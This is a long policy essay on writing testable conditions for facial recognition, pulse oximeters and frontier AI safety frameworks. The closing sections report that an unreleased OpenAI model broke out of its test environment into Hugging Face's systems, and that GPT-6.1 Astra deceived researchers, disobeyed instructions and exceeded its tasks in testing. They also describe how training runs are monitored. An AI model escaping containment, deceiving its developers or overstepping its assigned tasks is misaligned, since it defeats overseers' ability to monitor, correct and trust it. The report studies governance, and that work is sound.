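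The force also repeated its supplier's claim to have one of the least biased algorithms. Computer Weekly reported that NIST held no information to support the accuracy figures behind the claim. Jennings still cites false match rates of 0.0005 for White women and 0.0011 for Black women, and describes the difference of 0.0006 as the smallest of any algorithm at the time. The rate for Black women was still 2.2 times the rate for White women.

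### How Essex resumed

During the pause, the force asked Corsight to reduce the difference in detection rates, and Corsight said it had done so. Essex also raised the minimum image quality, because two of the three August false alerts involved small image files. The system now ignores a passer-by's face until it is 60 pixels wide and rejects watchlist pictures where the face is less than 100 pixels wide.

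The force then sought advice from Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser. According to Essex Police, Taylor advised against setting the threshold below 50 without exceptional need, and against setting it above 55 because the system would miss dangerous offenders. The force could use 51, but finding 1.7% more people was "not necessarily worth" a 0.23% increase in false alarms.

That comparison appears to use the laboratory's list of 180,000. On a list of 2,000, the increase would be about 0.0026%, or one extra false alert for every 39,000 people scanned. Lowering the threshold would therefore add far fewer false alerts in Essex than the advice suggests, at least on average across groups. According to Jennings, the Cambridge researchers had recommended a lower threshold.

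Essex resumed scanning in April 2026 at 55, the same setting as before. It said it was confident that this was equitable, "with no evidence of demographic disparity in outcomes". If the version now running includes Corsight's changes, neither study tested it. Under the force's own policy, new software is a reason to test again.

### Alerts do not reveal misses

The force was reassured because it had found no sign that officers' interventions and arrests after alerts differed between groups. But the Cambridge finding concerned who sets off an alert. Suppose 100 Black people and 100 White people on the watchlist pass the camera, the system finds 60 of the Black people and 50 of the White people, and officers arrest half of those found in each group. A review of the alerts would show identical arrest rates but would not reveal the difference in detection, because the people the system missed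 leave no record.

Running saved footage again at a lower threshold can find some of the people the live system missed. Essex did this after its first false alert, in October 2024, during a deployment that scanned 39,401 faces against a list of 1,322. The live system had given five alerts, four of them correct. At a threshold of 40, the rerun picked out four more people who looked like people on the list. The laboratory's figures would predict only one extra correct alert at 40 for every 15 at 55. Officers could not confirm the four new matches, and some may have been false, but the result suggests that the system finds a smaller share of the people on the list when used on the street than in the laboratory's test.

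Police have only a short time to do such checks. Essex Police delete the watchlist file within 24 hours and the footage within 31 days, so they have to plan a second run before the deployment. The second run also cannot find anyone who scores below the lower threshold.

Seeding gives a more direct measure. The police put volunteers on a separate "blue watchlist", send them past the camera during a deployment, and count how often the system recognises them. Because the police know who walked past, they can count misses as well as alerts. Essex's policy says officers and staff do this regularly.

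Showing that two groups' TPIRs are within ten points of each other takes about 170 independent passes per group if TPIR is near 89%, and about 430 if it is near 51%. Repeated passes by the same few officers would not be enough, because they are not independent. A force that used ten new volunteers from each group at every deployment would need 17 deployments in the first case and 43 in the second. Essex carried out 76 in about a year, so it could collect this evidence as part of its normal work.

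Seeded volunteers are easier to recognise than most people on a watchlist if their photographs are recent and they know where the camera is. Seeding is therefore better for detecting differences between groups than for estimating how many wanted people the system finds. If those differences come from old or poor watchlist photographs, seeding will understate them unless some volunteers are enrolled with similar photographs.

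### Few errors, large uncertainty

Monitoring also produces few false alerts to compare. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives Corsight's figures for the first 22 deployments after the pause: 353,000 faces, 173 alerts and no false matches. By the rule of three, the overall false alert rate is probably below one in 118,000, well within the College of Policing's limit. But the police have learned much less about the rate for smaller groups. If one face in 20 belonged to a Black person, the rate for Black people could be as high as one in 5,900.

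There were also surprisingly few false alerts before the pause. The four in 2.6 million faces were about a twelfth of what the laboratory's average rate would predict for a list of 2,000. If the crowd had a larger share of White people than the laboratory's volunteers, that would explain part of the difference. The force may also have counted only the false alerts on which officers acted. Its policy distinguishes alerts that an operator dismisses on screen from those that an officer finds wrong after speaking to the person. A count for monitoring should include both.

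London's Metropolitan Police scan far more often. Their live scanning led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the system falsely alerted on ten people in the same period, eight of whom were Black. Police did not stop four of the ten, and arrested none of the ten because of the false alert.

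Ten cases can be enough to suggest a difference. If 20% of the people scanned were Black, eight or more of the ten people falsely flagged would be Black by chance alone less than once in 10,000 times. If half were Black, this would happen about one time in 18. But ten cases give only a very rough estimate of the size of the difference. If 20% were Black, the estimated false alert rate for Black people would be 16 times the rate for everyone else, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 150.

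These figures also don't show the cause. The algorithm may confuse Black faces more often, or the watchlists may contain a large share of Black people. To tell the two apart, the Metropolitan Police would need to know the ethnic makeup of both the crowds and the lists.

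## Writing a condition that can be checked

Essex Police could resume scanning and call the system equitable because no rule specified what the force had to prove. Since 2020, legislators, police bodies and companies have written several conditions on the use of face recognition. A tester applying one would need to know which results pass, which fail and who decides.

### Virginia's 98%

From 2022 until July 2026, Virginia allowed police to use only algorithms that met a two-part condition. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, which covers campus police, required "at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more relevant datasets in a NIST report and "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. The Code's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* applied the same wording to the State Police. A state purchasing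 office decided which algorithms qualified, and suppliers had to send it new NIST results every year.

The statute set no false positive rate or match threshold, so an algorithm could pass at a worse setting and fail at a better one. In the British test of the Cognitec algorithm, the overall TPIR was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85. A rule requiring a TPIR of at least 98% would pass the algorithm at 0.80, where 5.5% of searches for Black people who were not in the database returned a wrong face, and fail it at 0.85, where 0.6% did.

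The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) shows how officials applied the statute. They approved algorithms that scored 98% on at least five datasets in NIST's one-to-one tests or three in its search tests. For searches, the list of approved algorithms cites results at "R=1, T=0", which appears to mean the share of searches that rank the right person first with no threshold. This score ignores false positives. The one-to-one route is better because NIST measures misses there at a fixed false match rate. But that rate is an average over everyone and applies to a single comparison, not a search.

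The directive repeated "minimal performance variations" without giving a number or specifying an error rate. Its list includes two algorithms from Corsight. In NIST's 2022 results for that company, which may be for a different version, miss rates were almost equal across groups but false match rates differed widely. An official would call such variation minimal if they looked at misses, but not if they looked at false matches.

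The 98% threshold can be read in two ways. The statute applied it to an algorithm's score on a dataset, while the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) describes it as 98% "across all demographic groups". Suppose an algorithm finds 85% of people from a group that makes up a tenth of the dataset, and 99.5% of everyone else. Its overall score is 98.05%, which meets the threshold for the dataset as a whole but not for every group.

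The act expired on 1 July 2026. A 2021 rule then took its place for campus police, barring them from buying or using face recognition unless a statute expressly authorises it. Legislators had asked for a report on accuracy across groups before the expiry date. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) had no data to analyse, because no police department had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024. Three of 154 departments said in a survey that they had used it. Two had withheld their data to protect investigations, and the third did not know it had to report.

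### Washington's "unfair" differences

The Revised Code of Washington's *Testing* (2020) requires an agency to test a system in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects, and to follow the developer's guidance. An agency that ignored a recommended threshold, as Amazon accused the ACLU of doing, could therefore breach the law. But the section sets no pass mark, so an agency could get poor results and deploy the system anyway.

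The Revised Code of Washington's *Performance differences across subpopulations* requires agencies to use suppliers that let independent testers check for "unfair performance differences". It covers age and disability, which Virginia left out. According to the Security Industry Association's *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* (2020), a supplier must mitigate any unfair differences within 90 days. Akin Gump's *Washington Passes Landmark Facial Recognition Law* says the supplier must develop a mitigation plan in that time, and notes that the law has no enforcement mechanism if an agency responds inadequately to the tests.

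A tester cannot determine from the word "unfair" which results trigger this duty. Hedden would not count unequal error rates as unfair in themselves, but a bystander whose group has ten times the false alerts probably would. "Mitigate" is just as vague, since a supplier that reduced a tenfold difference to a ninefold one would have mitigated it. The duty also falls on the supplier of a system that an agency already uses, so it is a duty to repair rather than a condition of deployment.

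### One false alert in 1,000

The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) advises British police that the false alert rate in live scanning "should be 0.1% or less" in "most scenarios". The government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* states that forces must follow the College's guidance. As defined in the College's *Terminology*, the rate includes alerts that an operator dismisses on screen, so a force cannot lower it by leaving out alerts that nobody acted on.

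A tester can check this limit, but it applies to the crowd as a whole. If 5% of passers-by belong to a group with an FPIR of 1.5%, and everyone else has an FPIR of 0.02%, the overall FPIR is 0.094%. The force is within the limit even though one group's rate is 75 times everyone else's.

The limit is also loose. Essex Police counted four false alerts in 2.6 million scans, but the limit would have allowed 2,600. With 350 correct alerts, nearly nine in ten alerts would have been wrong at that limit.

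Under the guidance, each force's senior responsible officer sets the acceptable level. According to the guidance, the number of false alerts depends greatly on the size of the crowd and less on the size of the watchlist. But a bystander's risk depends on the watchlist, not on how many other people walk past, so a limit meant to protect bystanders has to include a maximum watchlist size.

### The sales pauses of 2020

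The pauses that Amazon and Microsoft announced in 2020 depended on legislation, not on test results. Amazon gave Congress a year to pass rules but did not commit to any action if Congress failed to do so. Congress passed no such law, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause until further notice, without stating a condition for ending it.

Microsoft promised to wait for a national law grounded in human rights. Anyone can check whether Congress has passed a law, but Microsoft would decide whether that law was grounded in human rights. In 2024 the company went further and barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition.

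Each company could change its pledge on its own authority, and police could still buy from specialist suppliers such as Idemia.

### A numeric model from medicine

A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on a fingertip, shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Some devices read too high on darker skin, which can hide dangerously low oxygen. Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*.

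In January 2025 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, published draft guidance that sets numeric limits on the difference in pulse oximeter performance between groups. A manufacturer would recruit at least 150 healthy adults, lower their oxygen levels in a laboratory and compare the device's readings with blood samples. Staff would use a ten-shade chart to sort the volunteers into three groups by skin tone, each with at least a quarter of the volunteers. Each group would be at least 40% women and at least 40% men. At least half of the darkest group would also need a colour-meter reading below a set value, so a manufacturer could not fill that group with the lightest eligible volunteers.

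The device would have to meet three criteria:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Typical size of error across all volunteers (root mean square) | Below 3 percentage points |
| Largest difference in average error between any two skin tone groups | Below 3.5 points when true oxygen saturation is 70–85%, and below 1.5 points above 85% |
| Change in average error for a 100-point change in the colour meter's scale at the sensor | The same two limits |

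The manufacturer would have to establish each result with 95% confidence, so this is an equivalence test. Suppose a device reads 0.8 points higher for the darkest group than for the lightest when oxygen saturation is above 85%. If the standard error is 0.3 points, the 95% interval extends to 1.4 and the device passes. If the manufacturer tests fewer people and the standard error is 0.4, the interval extends to 1.6 and the device fails.

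The criteria compare average errors, so they can still miss large differences in how often each group gets dangerous ones. Suppose errors average zero in all three groups, with a standard deviation of 1 point in two groups and 3 points in the third. Given enough data, the device would meet all three limits. But a patient with a true saturation of 86% would get a reading of 90% or more about 9% of the time in the third group, and almost never in the others. Tests on healthy volunteers also cannot establish how a device performs on very sick patients.

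Manufacturers object mainly to the number of volunteers. The FDA's 2013 guidance asked for at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin, as MedTech Dive reported. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders* that two industry groups, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, called the minimum of 150 arbitrary. The association noted that the international standard recommends 24, and both groups warned that laboratories might lack the capacity for such large studies. They have a point about the fixed number, because a manufacturer whose device performs very similarly across groups could prove this with fewer people. The FDA could drop the minimum and keep the 95% requirement, which would still make each manufacturer test as many people as its device needs.

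A device that fails the criteria faces weak consequences. The guidance is non-binding and does not cover oximeters sold for general wellness. A device that meets the criteria could be labeled as performing comparably across skin tones, and the FDA would add it to a public list. The American Medical Association complained that the draft does not require labels to disclose known failures.

The guidance will replace the 2013 version only when it is final, according to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters*. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA publishes second-tier documents only if it has the resources.

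### Claims of "zero bias"

Some suppliers claim equal performance even where no rule requires it. In December 2024 the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its face recognition had "zero gender or racial bias". The software is used in products such as home security systems, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision*. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the company had trained its algorithms on images of about 100,000 people, though it advertised millions of faces, and that NIST's results undermined its claims.

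IntelliVision settled, and the FTC finalized the order in January 2025. According to Faegre Drinker, the order lasts 20 years and bars the company from misrepresenting how its software performs across genders, ethnicities and skin tones.

No test could have supported a claim of zero bias, because a test can only establish that a difference is smaller than a stated amount. The case does not limit how large a difference may be, and a supplier that openly reports a hundredfold difference has not deceived anyone. Consumer law can punish a supplier for submitting false figures under a parity condition, but someone has to write that condition first.

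### A draft clause for live scanning

The draft below is for a police force that scans crowds for suspects, and it uses Essex's settings. The limits are policy choices, and a legislature or regulator could reasonably choose different ones.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Use and setting | The force may scan public places for people wanted for serious offences, using a named software version, a match threshold of 55 and a watchlist of up to 2,000 faces. |
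| Affected people | The condition protects everyone the cameras scan and everyone on the watchlist. |
| Ranked criteria | FPIR comes first, then TPIR, then PPV. A good result on one does not excuse a failure on another. |
| Groups | Testers report results for Asian, Black and White women and men as six separate groups, and for three age bands. |
| Cap | In every group, at most one unlisted passer-by in 2,000 sets off an alert. |
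| Tolerance | TPIR differs by less than ten percentage points between any two groups. No group's FPIR is more than twice another's. |
| Floors | In every group, TPIR is at least 70% and PPV is at least 50%. |
| Evidence | For the cap, the TPIR floor and the TPIR tolerance, a system that breaks the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. Tests of TPIR use the force's own cameras, and faces that the software refuses count as misses. Tests of FPIR may use recorded footage and a longer watchlist. The force calculates PPV from each year's alerts. |
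| Tester | A laboratory independent of the force and the supplier publishes its plan before the test, and its results before scanning starts. |
| Changes | Only the regulator may approve a different threshold, a new software version or a longer watchlist, after publishing evidence that the system still meets the condition. |
| Expiry | Permission ends after 12 months unless the regulator renews it on new evidence. |
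| Failure | The force does not scan until tests have established the cap and the TPIR floor. If only the TPIR tolerance remains unproven, it may scan for six months while it collects evidence. If pooled alerts establish that one group's FPIR is more than twice another's, or a year's alerts put any group's PPV below 50%, it stops. |

At the cap of one in 2,000, a person who walked past the camera once at each of Essex's 76 deployments would have about a 4% chance of a false alert. A regulator who thinks that is too high can set a lower cap, but showing that a system meets it will take a larger test.

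The draft requires the force to prove that TPIR is nearly equal, but lets it scan until somebody proves that FPIR is unequal. The weaker test applies to FPIR, even though it is the most important criterion, because false alerts are too rare for any force to prove near-equality before it starts scanning. Forces that use the same software could pool their alerts to detect a difference sooner. The Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people, would be enough to stop scanning if 20% of the people scanned were Black, but not if half were. The rule therefore works only if forces estimate the makeup of the crowds they scan.

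The regulator has to approve higher thresholds as well as lower ones. Police chiefs' 2024 reversal shows the danger of lowering a threshold privately, but in the Cognitec test the highest threshold produced the largest differences in misses. New software also needs approval. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services found that the State Police's supplier updated its algorithm automatically during routine maintenance, so the software could change without anyone deciding to change it.

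### Applying the draft to Essex

On the two studies and the force's figures from before the August 2025 pause, Essex would have met some requirements and failed others:

| Requirement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FPIR of at most one in 2,000 in every group | Upper limit of about one in 2,300 for Black women in the laboratory's test | Met, if the watchlist resembles the laboratory's |
| TPIR of at least 70% in every group | 50.7% overall in the Cambridge study | Failed |
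| TPIR within ten points | Gap of 3.6 to 12.0 points between Black men and White men in the laboratory's test | Unproven |
| PPV of at least 50% in every group | 350 correct alerts and four false ones | Almost certainly met |

The first result takes some arithmetic. Of about 60 Black women in the laboratory's test, one set off false alerts against the list of 180,000, on half of her walks. The tester can be 95% confident that at most 7.7% of Black women would set off any false alerts. If that 7.7% all did so on half of their walks, the group's FPIR would be 3.8% against 180,000 faces and 0.043% against 2,000, which is about one in 2,300 walks.

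The laboratory balanced its list by ethnicity, so about a third of the faces were Black. If false matches occur only within an ethnic group, the upper limit stays below the cap as long as Black people make up no more than about 39% of Essex's list. The force does not routinely record that share, but would have to under the draft.

The system met the TPIR floor in the laboratory study, where the lowest group's rate was 86.5%, but not in the Cambridge study. The overall rate there was 50.7%, so at least one group must have been at or below that figure. The Cambridge result is the one that counts under the draft, which requires testing on the force's own cameras, and only the Cambridge researchers used them. Essex paused the scanning because of differences between groups, but the draft would have stopped it because the system identified too few of the people being sought.

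Essex could not have resumed in April 2026 without another test, because neither study covered the software after Corsight's later changes. Waiting would have had a downside, since the first 22 deployments after the pause led to 57 arrests. Someone who thinks finding half of the wanted people who walk past is worthwhile can argue for a floor of 45%. Essex would probably have met that floor, and could then have scanned for six months while it tested whether TPIR was nearly equal across groups.

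That test would need about 430 independent passes for each of six groups. If repeated walks are as alike as in the laboratory's test, the force would need about 900 volunteers in total, each walking past the camera ten times. Forces with the same software and similar cameras could share the work.

### Will precise numbers invite gaming?

Suppliers aim at whatever a condition measures. Under Virginia's rule, a supplier could raise its score by lowering its match threshold. Al-Faruque reports that AdvaMed warned that strict tests might lead makers of over-the-counter oximeters to sell them as wellness products, which the FDA does not review.

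If a condition is vague, a supplier can wait for the results and then choose the interpretation that suits it. Corsight could announce equal false match rates in 2022 because it chose which groups to compare. The draft limits this by requiring the laboratory to name its groups and measures in advance. It also counts refused faces as misses, so a supplier cannot improve its results by having the software skip difficult faces.

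A supplier could still game the test by tuning its software to the kind of volunteers and photographs that laboratories use, and the software could then do worse on real watchlists. Laboratories can recruit new volunteers for each annual test and enrol some of them with old or poor photographs, but they cannot reproduce every picture that police will use.

### Do vague words leave useful room for judgment?

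Virginia offers some support for this view. The statute required a score of 98% on one dataset, and officials used their discretion to ask for that score on three or five datasets. If algorithms improve, officials can tighten their reading of "minimal" without waiting for a new law. A fixed number can also be wrong for an emergency, such as a search for an armed attacker, when police might reasonably accept more false alerts.

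A condition can allow for regular revision and emergencies without vague wording. The legislature can name a regulator to set the limits and revise them each year. It can also let a named officer lower the threshold for 48 hours in an emergency, as long as the officer publishes the reasons afterwards. People still exercise judgment under such a rule, but outsiders can see who made each decision and when.

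Virginia's officials were free to define "minimal", but their 2025 directive gave no figure, and police could use the approved algorithms anyway. A legislature that cannot agree on a number can prevent this by banning use of the system until the regulator publishes one.

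## What frontier AI developers have promised to wait for

Developers of the most capable AI models have set conditions for their own products in policies known as frontier safety frameworks. Each framework names abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company needs before it continues training or releases a model with those abilities. The harms these frameworks address are far larger than a wrongful stop. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

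Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and other companies followed. These policies are voluntary, but lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on them, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

### From a dangerous ability to a decision

A framework starts with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company requires stronger safeguards. Operators can't adjust it on a running system as they can a match threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

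The company then tests whether a new model has reached the threshold. OpenAI begins with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached it. Specialists can follow up with slower work such as laboratory studies. A malicious user would try to get around the model's refusals, so the testers use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because somebody may later find a way to get more out of it.

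If the model has reached the threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, match each one with a safeguard and measure how well the safeguards work. Someone then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found conditions for halting development in eight of them.

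### What the three main frameworks require

The table covers version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's framework, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026. The table takes Google DeepMind's release condition from a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies.

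| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | The company judges that the benefits justify the risks, and keeps at least its present protections against chemical and biological misuse | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | An internal body approves a safety case before broad release |
| Evidence | Risk reports every three to six months, with reasons and test results | Reports on the model's abilities and on its safeguards | A documented safety case |
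| Decision-maker | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | An internal governance body |
| Exceptions | The strictest safeguards are recommendations to the industry, and bind Anthropic only in certain competitive situations | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a similar model without comparable safeguards | The company notes that its security measures work fully only if the industry adopts them |

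A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. None of the three conditions sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe or a level of confidence that the evidence must reach.

Anthropic's policy lists two sets of safeguards for each of four capability thresholds. The company expects to carry out the first set whatever its rivals do, and it recommends the second, more demanding set for every developer. For models that could automate AI research, the company's plan includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and tests of the model's behaviour. Its recommendation is that developers make a "strong argument" that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, which Anthropic might be unable to do even after completing its own plan.

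The same threshold shows how hard it is to define a dangerous ability. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Suppose developers normally triple their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

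Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. In the July version, it clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress level, because that trend might continue. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model over this threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. Its promises to delay development in response to competitors' conduct also apply only around this threshold. Anthropic decides when a model has crossed the threshold, and therefore when these duties begin, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can ask for a review at any time.

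OpenAI has two capability levels. At "High", the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model. At "Critical", where a model could create a new kind of threat, it must also have them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members and makes the decision, with or without the group's advice. The board can reverse that decision.

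OpenAI's framework gives examples of evidence, such as how often expert testers defeat a safeguard, but sets no pass mark. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, in the newsletter ailabwatch, objected that the document says little about how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The College of Policing's limit of one false alert in 1,000 has many faults, but a tester can calculate whether a force has exceeded it.

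Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a risk assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels for some risk areas. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels and a stricter security standard, but called the new governance section thin and noted that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment.

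### When rivals do not wait

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise remained through several revisions, but the tests behind it became less rigid. In October 2024 the company stopped using evaluations fixed in advance and instead required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led staff to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept risk "below acceptable levels".

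In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that contains no unconditional promise to stop (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on every developer's models, so one company's pause removes only part of it. If the others kept going with weak protections, they would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. A pause by one careful developer could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

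In place of the old promise, the company made commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

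Neither commitment applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for and probably the most dangerous of the three. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

In TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of METR raised a different objection, warning that without fixed tripwires, danger could build up gradually and never reach a point that forces anyone to stop. Regular risk reports partly address this, since Anthropic must publish its reasoning before and after a danger grows, but reporting a rising risk may not stop it. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the Future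 of Life Institute, a campaign group, attacked Anthropic in November 2026 for racing towards AI that can build itself.

OpenAI had dealt with the same problem in April 2025 by adding an exception. If a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of risk. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information showing that they are.

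Suppose safeguards had scores from 0 to 10. If OpenAI required an 8 and a rival released an equally capable model with a 3, OpenAI could lower its requirement to a 4. The worse the rival's safeguards, the further OpenAI could lower its own, and the easier it would be to argue that doing so adds little risk, because the danger would already exist. The exception is narrower than Anthropic's revision in one respect. It applies only after a rival has released a model and OpenAI has confirmed the release, whereas Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise before any such event.

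### Acting before a threshold is certain

Both companies have treated a model as meeting a condition when they were unsure whether it did. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a weapon of mass destruction. But it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models, so it acted as though the model had this ability.

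This placed the burden of proof correctly, because uncertainty led to more protection. But eight days earlier, on 14 May, the company had narrowed the required protection. According to the change log in Anthropic's policy, the security standard had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting around the model's refusals, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. The argument is reasonable, but an outsider cannot tell whether the company would have accepted it if the release had been a year away.

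In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Under its framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework contained no such standard. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

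OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that some training and testing of Astra continued under the new requirements. The company also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

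OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was Critical, the first the company had placed at that level. OpenAI released Astra that month with limits on access to the strongest cyber tools. Whether it followed its framework depends on what counts as having "specified" a standard. OpenAI could argue that the security requirements it wrote in August were the missing standard. A critic could answer that a company writing the standard while its model awaits release has a strong reason to write one the model can meet.

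Earlier, in July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was monitoring the model, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). When safeguards depend on estimates of ability, a low estimate can leave a model without the monitoring that would reveal the mistake.

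OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools for models at or above the level of Sol, an earlier model. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is much easier to check than "sufficiently minimize" because it specifies the evidence, the deadline and the consequence.

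### The model OpenAI held back

Later in September OpenAI decided not to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

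This is the clearest case of a developer giving up a product because of its own safety tests. It shows that a company can hold back a finished model, at least briefly, without a law or an agreement with its rivals. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so the case is weak evidence about whether a company would accept a year-long pause while its competitors continued.

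The decision also had little to do with a capability threshold, because GPT-6.1 fell short in alignment, which is how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for models with High cyber abilities that OpenAI uses widely inside the company, and it treats lying to users as evidence against a claim that a model follows instructions. But it sets no limit on how often a model may lie or disobey, so readers cannot tell which of GPT-6.1's results fell short or what GPT-6.2 had to achieve. OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 without clearly breaking its published rules.

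*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the decision, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

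### Agreement that risk is low, on weak evidence

Anthropic's risk reports come closest to safety cases among the documents the three companies publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, divides its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims. One claim is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four lines of evidence support it:

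| Evidence | What Anthropic concludes about hidden misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour | Somewhat unlikely |
| Review of how the company trained these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' behaviour | Unlikely |

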